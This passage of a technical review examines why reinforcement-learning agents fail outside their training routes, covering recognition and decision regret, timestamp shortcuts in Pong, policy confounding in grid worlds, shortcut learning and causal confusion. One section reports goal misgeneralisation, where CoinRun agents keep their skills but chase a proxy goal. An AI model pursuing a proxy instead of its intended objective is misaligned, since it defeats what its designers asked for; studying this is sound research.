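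A physical experiment gave a similar result for closely matched starts. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) trained an agent to raise or lower the drag on a cylinder in flowing water by rotating it, then replayed its recorded actions without observations. In one task, the agent increased drag by 25.5% and the replays by 23.2%. In the other, the agent reduced drag by 32.4% and the replays by 32.1%. Before each run, they waited 60 seconds for the flow to settle, which made the starting conditions similar but not identical. They did not test replays from a deliberately disturbed flow, so the experiment shows only that a good action sequence can work despite small differences in the start state.

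Reading the state doesn't guarantee recovery either. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) studied simulated robot arms trained to imitate demonstrations rather than to earn rewards. On two tasks, policies that read the state before every action failed almost completely. Policies that read it only once every 25 actions did much better. The researchers generated fresh demonstrations throughout training, so a shortage of data can't explain the result.

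One possible explanation is that choosing an action more often gives errors more chances to accumulate. But Park and Levine point out that in other work, a policy that chose every action separately, but from an outdated state, performed as well as the longer action sequences. Whatever the cause, these results do not favour a pure clock, because the successful policies still consulted the state every 25 steps. They show that the decision head matters as well as the encoder. In the three-state environment, the head already has the right action for each state, so an accurate encoder is enough for recovery. But a robot that drifts away from its demonstrations may recognise where it is and still have no good action to take.

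## How over-specification differs from missing information

To tell an over-specified representation from an under-specified one, Hüyük and colleagues divide the lost return between the encoder and the decision head.

### Splitting the lost return

Let V(ρ, π) be the expected return of an agent with encoder ρ and decision head π, and let V* be the highest return that any such pair can earn in the same environment. The regret of a particular agent (ρ₀, π₀) is V* − V(ρ₀, π₀). Between these two values lies max_π V(ρ₀, π), the return of the best possible head for the encoder ρ₀. It divides the regret into two parts:

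recognition regret = V* − max_π V(ρ₀, π)

decision regret = max_π V(ρ₀, π) − V(ρ₀, π₀)

Recognition regret is the return the agent loses because of its encoder, even with the best possible head. Decision regret is the return it loses by using its present head instead of the best head for that encoder. In these definitions, the head uses only the current code to choose an action, and the choice may be random. The head has no memory or clock of its own, so the encoder has to supply anything the agent needs to remember.

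Take the noisy encoder for the three-state environment, which outputs a random code on 10% of steps. With the best head it earns 3.992 from state 0, where the optimum is 4.263, so its recognition regret is 0.271. If the head also picks a random action on 10% of steps, the return drops to 3.705, which adds a decision regret of 0.287. (Hüyük's team gives 0.312, because their calculation adds the probabilities of the two kinds of error without allowing for steps on which both occur.)

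For an agent that trains in one environment and faces another, the relevant quantity is the generalisation regret:

generalisation regret = V*_test − V_test(ρ_train, π_train)

Generalisation regret splits in the same way, with every value measured in the test environment. An older measure, generalisation error, is the agent's training return minus its test return. The timestamp agent earns 4.263 from state 0 in training and 0.900 from state 1 in testing, so its generalisation error is 3.363. Its generalisation regret is larger, at 3.837, because state 1 is closer to the reward and a good agent would earn 4.737 from there.

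### Retraining only the decision head

Outside small examples nobody knows the optimal return or the best head, so Hüyük and colleagues estimate both by training. The procedure needs three returns, all measured in the test environment:

- **A:** the return of an agent that trained there from scratch.
- **B:** the return of the original encoder, with its weights frozen, under a new head that trained there.
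- **C:** the return of the original agent.

The estimated recognition regret is A − B, and the estimated decision regret is B − C. If the training environment and the agent are both sound but the agent fails in the test, the representation is over-specified when decision regret is larger and under-specified when recognition regret is larger.

The estimate of B depends on how well the new head is trained. If that training stalls at a mediocre policy, B comes out too low, and the encoder appears to have lost more information than it did. A high B is therefore strong evidence that the encoder kept enough information for the test, while a low B is weaker evidence that it did not.

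As a check, Hüyük's team trained agents on a maze and on Pong while replacing a fraction of the head's actions with random ones. They then froze the encoder, lifted the restriction and retrained the head. Most of the regret in both environments was decision regret, as it should be when the fault is in the head. This is a fairly easy case, since an agent that sometimes acts at random still needs a good encoder to choose its other actions.

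### The timestamp encoder and the colour encoder

In the worked example, the test differs from training in two ways: the episode starts in state 1, and the numbers in the images are grey instead of red, green or blue. The colour change does not affect the timestamp encoder because the timestamp is black throughout. With its trained head, the encoder earns 0.900.

A different head can do much better with the same codes. It takes action 1 for code 0, action 0 for code 1 and action 1 for code 2. This produces the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … and keeps the agent alternating between states 1 and 2, which earns the optimal return of 4.737. The recognition regret is therefore 0, and the decision regret accounts for the whole loss of 3.837. If the test starts in state 2, the original head earns 1.000 and a new one earns the full 5.263, so the recognition regret is again 0 and none of the loss is attributed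 to the encoder.

But the new head has only memorised another route. If the agent starts from state 0 again, it moves to state 1, turns back and never collects a reward. With an encoder that reads the number, one head is optimal from all three starts, whereas the timestamp encoder needs a different head for each.

The second encoder in the example looks for red, green or blue pixels. That identifies the state perfectly in training, but on grey images the encoder outputs a random code. The trained head then takes action 1 on two thirds of steps and action 0 on the rest, wherever the agent is. Its returns satisfy

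v₀ = γ(⅓v₀ + ⅔v₁), v₁ = γ(⅓v₀ + ⅔v₂), v₂ = 1 + γ(⅔v₀ + ⅓v₁),

which gives v₁ = 2.360. A new head can learn nothing from the codes, so the best it can do is to take action 1 every time. The agent then cycles through states 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0 and collects a reward on every third step:

γ + γ⁴ + γ⁷ + … = γ/(1 − γ³) = 3.321.

Hüyük and colleagues write down this series but give its sum as 2.989, which is the return from state 0. The correct sum is 3.321. This makes the recognition regret 4.737 − 3.321 = 1.416, not the published 1.748, and the decision regret 3.321 − 2.360 = 0.961, not 0.629. Recognition regret falls from 74% of the loss to 60% but remains the larger part, so the conclusion that the colour encoder is under-specified still holds.

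| Encoder and test | Optimum | Best new head | Trained head | Recognition regret | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp, grey images, start 1 | 4.737 | 4.737 | 0.900 | 0 | 3.837 |
| Colour, grey images, start 1 | 4.737 | 3.321 | 2.360 | 1.416 | 0.961 |
| Colour, grey images, start 0 | 4.263 | 2.989 | 2.022 | 1.274 | 0.966 |

In the last row, only the images differ from training; the start state does not change. The split is much the same, so the colour encoder's poor performance has little to do with the start state.

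Decision regret can be positive even when a code contains nothing useful. On grey images, the colour encoder outputs pure noise, yet a new head still recovers 0.961 because always taking action 1 is a better blind strategy than mixing the two actions.

### Coloured doors in a maze

Nobody can read off what a trained network's encoder has kept, so Hüyük and colleagues controlled it by filtering the images before they reached the network. Their first test bed was the maze in which the door's colour reveals its position during training, while every door and key in the test is grey. The maze is a 3-by-3 grid, and the door is equally likely to be in each of its three positions. The team trained agents of the same design with PPO for 50,000 time steps, ran each for 1,024 test episodes and repeated the whole experiment five times. They scaled rewards so that regret could not exceed 1.

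The filters hid the door's position, colour, both or neither. They hid position by adding false doors of the same colour, and colour by painting every key and door grey. A further variant gave each combination of object and colour its own input symbol, which makes it harder for a network to learn that a red door and a green door are both doors.

| What the agent sees | Regret in training | Generalisation regret | Recognition part | Decision part |
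|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maze as it is | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.264 ± 0.388 | 0.647 ± 0.365 |
| Position but not colour | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Colour but not position | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.607 ± 0.227 | 0.230 ± 0.217 |
| Neither | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.256 ± 0.101 | 0.023 ± 0.028 |
| One symbol per object and colour | 0.002 | 0.968 | 0.536 ± 0.342 | 0.432 ± 0.297 |

The agent that saw position but not colour lost no return in the test, so the grey mazes were not harder in themselves. The agent that saw everything lost nearly all the achievable return, mostly because of its decision head, and the researchers call its representation over-specified. The agent that saw colour but not position lost almost as much, mostly because of its encoder, and they call its representation under-specified.

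They also measured the average distance between codes from different mazes. In the agent that saw everything, two mazes with the door in the same place but in different colours had quite different codes, and the codes for grey mazes were even further from the rest. In the agent that saw only colour, the codes differed only by colour. These distances agree with the regrets and do not depend on how well any new head trained.

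Individual runs vary a lot around these averages, though. For the agent that saw everything, the recognition regret has a mean of 0.264 and a standard deviation of 0.388 over five runs. Since this regret cannot fall much below zero, at least one run must have had a value above 0.6. The encoder was the main problem in that run, although the set-up was the same as in the others.

The agent that saw neither colour nor position is a case of missing information without overfitting. It lost 0.279 in both training and the test. In the test, it received the same images as the agent that saw only colour in training, because the false doors hid the position and everything was grey. Yet the recognition regret was 0.607 for the agent trained on coloured mazes and only 0.256 for the one trained on grey mazes, so the filter alone does not explain the higher figure. Much of it seems to come from what the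 encoder learned, or failed to learn, while colour revealed the answer.

Hüyük and colleagues label the agent in the last row "extremely over-specific" because its input format makes colour hard to ignore and it encodes every maze as a separate case. But its measured recognition regret is larger than its decision regret, which by their own rule would make it under-specified. With standard deviations of about 0.3, five runs are too few to tell which is truly larger. The recognition regret may be high because the symbol for a grey door never occurred in training, so the weights attached to it kept their random initial values.

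### A frame counter in Pong

The Pong experiments are closer to the timestamp example because the misleading cue is a clock, a progress bar above the playing field that counts frames. The game was deterministic and ended at the first point. Beside the field, the researchers placed a decorative picture that a randomly initialised network generated from the positions of the ball and paddles. Each game used one of two such networks, so the picture contained the full state of play in one of two visual styles.

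One test used the idle actions described earlier, which advance the game but not the counter. The other kept the usual start but took the decorations from two new networks. All four agents had learned to play almost perfectly in training, with regrets of at most 0.023.

| What the agent sees | New starts: total | Recognition | Decision | New decorations: total | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
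| Field, counter and decorations | 0.655 | 0.003 | 0.652 | 0.699 | 0.002 | 0.696 |
| Field and decorations | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.642 | 0.001 | 0.641 |
| Field only | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Counter only | 0.954 | 0.737 | 0.217 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.021 |

Removing the counter cut the loss from new starts from 0.655 to 0.001. Agents without a counter played almost perfectly from the same new positions as the agents with one. This rules out the explanation, left open by Witty and colleagues' Amidar experiment, that the agent cannot cope with positions it has not met before.

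The agent that saw everything is the clearest example of an over-specified representation in these experiments. A new head trained on its frozen encoder recovered 0.652 of the 0.655. The encoder's output must therefore have already contained enough information about the ball and paddles for near-perfect play, but the original head had come to depend on the counter.

For the agent that saw only the counter, a new head recovered 0.217, and the remaining 0.737 was recognition regret. Hüyük and colleagues call this representation under-specified. When the decorations changed, the same agent lost 0.023, as much as in training, and only the agent that saw just the playing field lost less. Relying on a counter can therefore protect an agent against changes in decoration, even though it does severe harm when the start state changes.

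### Why the same kind of clock gets both labels

An encoder that reads only the time is over-specified in the worked example but under-specified in Pong, because the tests differ. The worked example has a single new start, so by the induction argument for fixed starts, a clock can support a new list of actions that is optimal. The Pong test draws one of 21 delays at random, and the delay can't be inferred from the counter, so one list of actions has to serve for all 21.

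The three-state environment shows the change of label in a single example. Suppose each episode starts in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability. The optimal return is 4.263 from state 0 and 4.737 from state 1, an average of 4.500. The trained head earns 4.263 from state 0 and 0.900 from state 1, an average of 2.582. With three timestamp codes and two actions, there are eight deterministic heads. The best one always takes action 1 and earns 2.989 from state 0 and 3.321 from state 1, an average of 3.155.

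The recognition regret is then 1.345 and the decision regret 0.573, so most of the regret now comes from the encoder, which contributed none with one new start. The next table shows results for different shares of episodes that begin in state 1, again with deterministic heads.

| Share starting in state 1 | Optimum | Best head | Trained head | Recognition regret | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
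| 0% (training) | 4.263 | 4.263 | 4.263 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 4.382 | 3.422 | 3.422 | 0.959 | 0 |
| 50% | 4.500 | 3.155 | 2.582 | 1.345 | 0.573 |
| 75% | 4.618 | 3.553 | 1.741 | 1.066 | 1.812 |
| 100% | 4.737 | 4.737 | 0.900 | 0 | 3.837 |

The agent and its encoder are the same in every row. When fewer than about 34% of episodes start in state 1, the trained head is still the best available, so retraining it achieves nothing. Above roughly 69%, decision regret becomes the larger part and the label changes to over-specified.

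The label also depends on how finely the encoder records the time. An encoder that kept the exact step number, instead of reducing it to three codes, could use a trick in the 50% case. Action 0 takes the agent to state 0 from either start, so a head that begins with action 0 knows where it is from step 1 onwards and can follow the optimal route from there. This earns γ × 4.263 = 3.837. No other fixed sequence does better, since every sequence that begins with action 1 leaves the two possible states unmerged for longer than the early reward is worth. (The figure coincides with the earlier decision regret because both equal γ³ + γ⁵ + γ⁷ + ….)

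An agent with the three-code encoder cannot follow this plan, because the plan needs action 1 at step 1 and action 0 at step 3, and the encoder gives both steps the same code. With the exact clock, the recognition regret is 0.663 and the decision regret is 1.255, so the representation again counts as over-specified. But with either encoder, the trained agent takes the same actions, fails from the same start and loses 1.918 on average.

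In Pong the agent cannot merge the starts this way, at least until its paddle first hits the ball, because the paddle does not affect the ball's path before then. A head that receives only the counter cannot determine how far the ball has travelled. It may still return some balls by moving the paddle to the right place early, which could account for part of the 0.217 it recovered.

Bennett (2026), in *Regret Is Weighted Forgetting*, derives the dependence on the test exactly for a simpler problem, in which an agent places yes-or-no bets knowing only a code of its history and which bet is on offer. Each situation has a weight, which is its probability times the penalty for a wrong bet. Among situations with the same code and bet, let A be the total weight of those where "yes" is right and B the total weight of those where "no" is right. The agent has to treat these situations alike, so it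 loses at least the smaller of A and B. Adding up these minima over every combination of code and bet gives the regret that no policy using the representation can avoid, and any further loss is avoidable.

Applied loosely to the clock, this explains the table. With a single start, each step number corresponds to one state, so there is no conflict. With two possible starts, the agent may be in state 1 or state 2 after its first move, and these states require opposite actions. But a bet in Bennett's setting does not affect what happens next, so his formula would not account for the merging trick, in which the agent uses a move to remove the conflict.

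### Two readings of "over-specified"

"Over-specification" has two meanings in the work of Hüyük and colleagues, and they usually but not always agree. The abstract of the published version uses the informal meaning, which depends on whether a representation contains too many features or too few. The formal definition is based on regret and depends only on which part of the loss is larger.

Judged by its content, a clock-only code looks under-specified in every test because it holds only one spurious feature. The appendix calls it over-specified, partly because a timestamp belongs to one particular image while the number belongs to a whole class of images. "Specific" here refers to how few images a feature applies to, rather than how much information the code holds.

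Judging an encoder by the content of its code gives a stable result, because what the encoder responds to does not change when a tester alters the mix of start states. It also helps with prevention, since a designer who knows that the code includes a counter can remove the counter. The content can be checked without retraining, as in the comparison of maze codes. However, knowing the content does not settle whether it does harm. For example, a car's colour in a driving agent's code may be harmless if the head ignores it.

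Measuring regret shows whether a new head would be enough. For the Pong agent that saw everything, it was, though the agent's test score could not have shown this. The result holds only for the test that produced it, so calling an encoder over-specified requires naming the test. The timestamp encoder, for example, is over-specified for episodes that start in state 1 but under-specified for an even mix of episodes starting in states 0 and 1.

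A tester can reduce this dependence by requiring the new head to handle many start states at once. An encoder can then no longer pass by supporting a separate memorised route for each start, so low recognition regret means that the code contains something close to the state.

Suau and colleagues instead see the danger in representations with too little information, which lead the agent to treat different states as the same, a fault known as state aliasing. In their grid world with a clock, the time-only representation contains a superfluous variable, but it fails after a detour because it omits the agent's location. They use the mathematics of state abstraction, which usually aims to remove irrelevant detail, because they regard removing too much and confusing states as the same phenomenon.

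Suau and colleagues' criterion also classifies cases differently from recognition regret. In Suau's version of Key2Door, where the agent can see whether it has the key, training permits a code that keeps only the location from location 3 onwards. Suppose the agent starts at location 6 without the key. It has to walk left through locations 5, 4 and 3 to fetch the key, then right through the same cells. Each cell has the same code in both directions, so no deterministic head can complete the trip. This encoder therefore has recognition regret even with a single new start. An exact clock would have none in that case, because a head could store the whole trip as a list of moves. Both codes break the full Markov condition, and by Suau and colleagues' criterion both contain too little information.

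The Pong agent that saw everything failed even though its code held enough information for near-perfect play. This is consistent with the account of Suau and colleagues, but the two groups assess information at different points in the network. Suau and colleagues do not divide the network into an encoder and a head. They describe variables that a policy or value function learns to ignore, whether the early layers discard the ball's position or the last layers disregard it. In their terms, the agent used too little information about the ball when choosing actions, even though its encoder's output contained everything it needed and a counter as well.

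## Shortcut learning and the correlations an agent creates by its own behaviour

The Pong agent that came to depend on its frame counter had learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which draws most of its examples from image classifiers, defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions, such as those of the real world. The timestamp encoder fits this definition, but unlike a classifier, which finds misleading correlations already in its data, a reinforcement learning agent helps to produce them.

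### Shortcuts in a fixed data set

One network recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, because it has learned to detect the grass. Another seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

Testing a model on new examples of the same kind as its training data reveals ordinary overfitting, but not a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with this layout, but when the shapes could appear anywhere, it did no better than guessing because it had learned their positions. Position and shape both predicted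 the training labels perfectly, so nothing in the training images identified shape as the intended rule.

The timestamp encoder also passes every test that repeats the training conditions. More episodes from state 0 would never reveal the fault.

If two rules fit the training data equally well, fit alone can't determine which one a network learns. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with two features and made the less predictive one larger in scale. When the difference was big enough, networks relied more on the less predictive feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models. With images, a standard vision network relied more on the larger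 of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one was more predictive.

In the images of the three-state environment, the time is clear and the number is noisy, so the time is probably the more available feature. Once the agent keeps to one route, the time also predicts the state perfectly. But Hermann and colleagues studied classifiers with fixed labels, so applying their result to an agent is an extrapolation.

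Planted shortcuts also occur in reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent to answer 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 mathematical ones, for which a Python interpreter helps. In one run, they put a tag that looked like a web-index label on every factual question. Adding the same tag to school mathematics problems after training raised the share of searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Tags suggesting programming on the mathematical training questions had little effect on the use of Python for factual questions. The agent had made hardly any progress on the mathematics during training, and Yang and colleagues found shortcuts only for the tool it had learned to use well. One plausible reason is that responding to a search cue brings no reward until searching itself does. The tag appeared on the factual questions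 whatever the agent did, so the agent's behaviour did not create this correlation.

### How a policy makes the clock informative

The three-state environment shows how much the link between the clock and the state depends on the agent's behaviour. Suppose that every episode starts in state 0 and that the agent takes the best action with probability q at each step. A wrong action always leads to state 0. The table gives the chance that the agent is in the rewarded state, state 2, at two consecutive steps.

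| Share of best actions (q) | In state 2 at step 49 | In state 2 at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random behaviour) | 17% | 17% |
| 90% | 42% | 43% |
| 99% | 19% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

When the agent behaves randomly, whether the step number is odd or even gives no information about the state this late in an episode. It gives almost none at 90%, but it is a useful predictor at 99% and a perfect one at 100%. Only the policy differs between rows; the images, transitions and start state are the same.

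A designer can check a set of photographs for misleading backgrounds before training a classifier, but a similar check would not reveal the clock as a good predictor here, because it becomes one only when the agent is close to optimal. After that, the correlation can sustain itself, because an agent that acts on the clock repeats the same route, which keeps the clock predictive.

### Policy confounding

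In statistics, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlate in a misleading way. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is severely ill. Severe illness also leads to worse outcomes, so the treatment can look harmful in the records even if it helps. If u is the hidden severity, the expected outcome r of treatment a for a patient with observed condition s is

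E[r | s, a] = Σ_u E[r | s, a, u] Pr(u | s, a).

The weights Pr(u | s, a) reflect which patients the doctors chose to treat. To find the effect of the treatment itself, one has to imagine assigning it regardless of severity. The do-operator, a notation from causal inference, expresses this:

E[r | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[r | s, a, u] Pr(u | s).

Suau and colleagues use the term policy confounding for cases where the common cause is the agent's own policy, which influences both what the agent observes now and what it observes later. They apply the do-operator to the code instead of the action. A representation Φ is confounded by a policy π if, for some state s and action a,

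R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a) or Pr^π(next code | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(next code | do(Φ(s)), a).

The right side of each inequality covers every state with that code, while the left side covers only those the policy visits. In effect, the definition tests whether a prediction that holds along the agent's usual routes would still hold elsewhere.

The main example is a T-maze in which a green or purple signal, visible only in the starting cell, shows which goal gives a reward. An agent that moves at random can reach either goal after either signal, so it needs to remember the colour. A trained agent may always move up first after green and down first after purple, then take the shortest path to the goal. If the two paths share no cells after the start, the agent can tell from its location which signal it saw, so it can forget the colour without losing any reward.

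Now suppose the code contains only the location, and the agent is at the green goal. Under the trained policy the reward is always +1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. Under do(location = green goal), the signal may have been either colour, so the reward may be +1 or −1. The two sides differ, so the code is confounded. The signal influences the first action, which influences every later location, so the signal and location are correlated through the agent's own choice.

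### Why a smaller code is a warning sign

Suau and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that a policy π has confounded a π-Markov code if the code uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov code. Such a code is sufficient under π but leaves out something the agent would need in general.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the smaller code is not confounded. Its predictions are then correct for every state that shares a code, including states the policy never visits. This is the full Markov condition, so the smaller code is Markov and the larger code contained a variable it did not need. That contradicts the assumption that the larger code was minimal.

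The theorem does not cover the clock directly, because no minimal code for this kind of task includes the time, so a clock is not a subset of the variables in one. The argument still applies, because it shows that any code free of confounding is Markov, and a bare clock is not Markov. In the three-state environment, the timestamp encoder outputs code 2 at every even step after the first. Under the trained policy, the agent is always in state 2 at those steps and collects a reward of 1. With other behaviour, it could be in any of the three states, and in two of them the reward is 0.

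An agent in the T-maze can remember the signal all the way to the goal and earn exactly the same return as one that forgets it. We therefore can't tell from the reasoning above which code a network will learn, and we need experiments to find out whether agents do forget the signal.

### Experiments in three grid worlds

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and DQN in three small environments, with ten random seeds for each. They regularly tested the agents in altered versions of these environments, which forced them off their usual routes.

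| Environment | What the agent can ignore on its usual route | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The signal, after the first move | Ice in the middle pushes the agent from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse |
| Key2Door | Whether it has been to the key, from the third cell onwards | The episode starts in the second-to-last cell, near the door |
| Diversion | Which of two rows it is in | A sign forces the agent from the top row into the bottom row |

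The problem can occur without forgetting. In Diversion, the agent observes its column and row at every step, so it needs no memory. But the best route stays in the top row, so the row number never changes once the agent has settled on that route, and the network can learn to ignore it.

With PPO, test return rose and then fell in all three environments, as described earlier for Key2Door. DQN agents with a memory of 100,000 steps performed optimally in both versions and continued to do so long after they had converged.

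Suau and colleagues tested whether the agent had stopped using the signal, since a fall in return does not prove this by itself. They gave the PPO network its last ten observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training the difference was negligible. After 10,000 steps the signal had a strong influence in the top right cell, near the goals. By 100,000 steps that influence had disappeared, while the influence in the starting cell had grown. The route to the goal takes about eight moves, so the signal was still among the ten observations and the agent could have used it, as it had earlier in training.

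DQN's success depended on old data. Its performance in the altered T-maze declined when its replay buffer held only the latest 10,000 steps, and buffer size also made a difference in the other two environments. The agents explored at a decreasing rate for the first 20,000 steps and then stopped, so the smaller buffer had lost all of that exploratory experience by step 30,000. The published settings imply runs of about 100,000 steps, so the larger buffer would never have discarded anything. The comparison is therefore good evidence that varied data prevents the fault, but it does not show that off-policy learning would prevent it in a run much longer than the buffer.

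Continued exploration can sometimes replace a large memory. In the T-maze, DQN with the small memory still worked in the test when it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. PPO also worked when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. The same measures helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door.

Suau later published figures that suggest why Key2Door is harder. They come from the later version of the task, in which the agent can see whether it has the key and can move only left or right. The table gives the chance that an agent at location 6, near the door, has the key.

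| Probability of the best action | Has the key at location 6 | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random behaviour) | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| 0.6 | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

If random actions replace 20% of an otherwise optimal agent's choices, and half of those random actions happen to be the best ones, the agent takes the best action 90% of the time. It then almost never reaches location 6 without the key, so the training data rarely breaks the correlation between location and key. In the T-maze, by contrast, a couple of random vertical moves are enough to put the agent on the path that belongs to the other signal. Whether the noise produces combinations that break the false correlation matters more than how much noise there is.

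The same figures could explain why a large memory succeeded in Key2Door where noise failed. Early in training, the agent behaves almost randomly, and it doesn't have the key on about one in six visits to location 6. A large enough memory retains these counterexamples.

PPO's failure is not inevitable either, since Suau later attributed it largely to a common way of rescaling its advantage estimates. All of these results come from tiny grid worlds built to exhibit the effect, and they don't show how often it occurs in realistic tasks.

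### The same trigger, a different fault

Moving the start exposes the problem in both Key2Door and the timestamp example, but the agent lacks a different kind of information in each. In Key2Door, an agent that starts near the door behaves as it always has in that cell and walks to the door without the key.

When the episode starts in state 1, the timestamp encoder needs only a new decision head. In Key2Door, the agent has learned to act only on its location and no longer uses whether it has been to the key, which is part of the state the task needs.

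A location-only code is therefore under-specified for this test, in the sense used by Hüyük and colleagues. Suau and colleagues did not freeze the encoder and retrain the head, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether the trained network's internal code had lost the history or only its last layers ignored it. A drop in return after the start state changes is therefore not enough to diagnose over-specification.

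### Goal misgeneralisation

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. They trained agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

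The correlation here came from the level design rather than policy confounding, because the coin was at the right-hand end however the agent played. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in a maze with the reward in the top right corner. Those agents, however, kept using the corner as a proxy until the reward could appear in quite a large region around it.

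Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralisation only when training is varied enough to teach robust skills. With less varied training, they say, agents tend to memorise simple action sequences. The timestamp agent is an example, since it has learned a list of moves but no skill that works from a different start state. More varied levels may therefore prevent this memorisation but produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal, unless the levels also break the correlation between the reward and its proxy.

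The two failures can be hard to tell apart by watching the agent. Langosco and colleagues distinguish them formally by asking whether the behaviour is more probable under a range of goal-directed agents than under a range of policies that optimise nothing. When the timestamp agent starts in state 1, it ends up alternating between states 0 and 1. From step 3 onwards, its moves match those of an agent that earns its reward in state 1, so someone watching a short recording could conclude that it had learned the wrong goal. Starting the clock at 1 shows that it had not, because the agent then collects every available reward.

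### Causal confusion in imitation learning

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the expert's braking very well but fails on the road, because the light is an effect of braking. A network that cannot see the dashboard learns to watch for pedestrians and drives better.

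De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in several control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. In Atari games, the action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The networks predicted the expert's choices on unseen recordings almost perfectly, but when they controlled the game, they needed many more demonstrations to play well, or never did. De Haan and colleagues also cite similar driving results from Wang and colleagues. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one without it, but it drove about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

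In these cases, the expert's behaviour creates the correlation. It is fixed before the learner begins, so the learner cannot strengthen it by practising. The failure also unfolds differently. A brake light responds to the learner's own actions, so an agent that has not yet braked sees no light and continues not to brake. This agent can fail from an ordinary start, whereas an agent that relies on the timestamp, which advances whatever the agent does, plays perfectly until something moves it off its route.

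Intervention, which means setting a variable by hand and seeing what changes, can help with both problems. Switching the brake light on and off would not change the expert's driving, which would show that the light is irrelevant. de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of the input variables, then found the right subset by questioning the expert or doing trial runs. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead varies the system's starting state to detect and mask misleading variables without questioning the expert. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks a variable that the expert uses.

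Researchers still disagree about the diagnosis. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that some earlier researchers reject the causal explanation and blame the shift in states that occurs when the learner's actions feed back into its inputs. In their assessment, each known instance has needed its own fix or resource-intensive questioning of the expert, and no one has shown that a fix for one instance works for another.

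### Out of trajectory or out of distribution?

Suau and colleagues treat failures off the agent's usual route as a special case of out-of-distribution generalisation, the wider problem of coping with data unlike the training data. They illustrate the difference with an office robot that fetches coffee and makes photocopies. The quickest way to the coffee machine is a corridor. When someone blocks the corridor, the robot goes through the printer room and returns with copies instead of coffee. This is an out-of-trajectory failure because the robot could have taken that route at any time during training. A wet floor or a request for a glass of water, by contrast, would be new to it.

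They admit that a blocked corridor also changes the environment. The same objection applies to two of their three experiments, since the ice and the diversion sign alter what happens when the agent moves. If the test changes the transitions, readers can fairly ask in what sense the agent is still in the same environment.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) calls a state reachable if at least one policy has some chance of encountering it during training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same idea to define a type of test in which every start state is reachable. By this standard, the ice and the sign are mostly harmless, because neither appears in what the agent observes and both leave it in a situation it could have reached in the original environment by choosing other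 moves. The DQN results support this. The agents handled the ice and the sign without having trained with them, so the altered versions required only knowledge that could be learned in the original ones.

The coffee robot is a less clear case. It has to notice the obstruction and choose a detour, and taking the detour for coffee was never the best choice in training. If it had just stood in front of the barrier, it would have been failing to cope with something new, so only its behaviour in the printer room shows whether it has the habit.

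Moving the start avoids this difficulty because the rewards and transitions don't change, but whether the new start was reachable in training then depends on what counts as part of the state. In the first version of Key2Door, the agent relies on a history of locations. Every history in training begins at the left-hand end, so the agent can be near the door without the key, but it can't have a history that begins there. Likewise, in the three-state environment, the agent can reach state 1 in training, but not at time 0. The moved start is therefore out of distribution if the clock counts as part of the state, and only out of trajectory if it doesn't.

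The distinction can hold if states are described only by the variables in a minimal Markov code, meaning those that rewards and transitions depend on. A test is then out of trajectory if every state in it, described this way, was reachable in training and has the same best actions as before. The moved start in the three-state environment qualifies, as do the delayed starts in Pong, since the agent could have produced the same positions by waiting. The Amidar board with one segment already filled in does not qualify, because it was unreachable in training.

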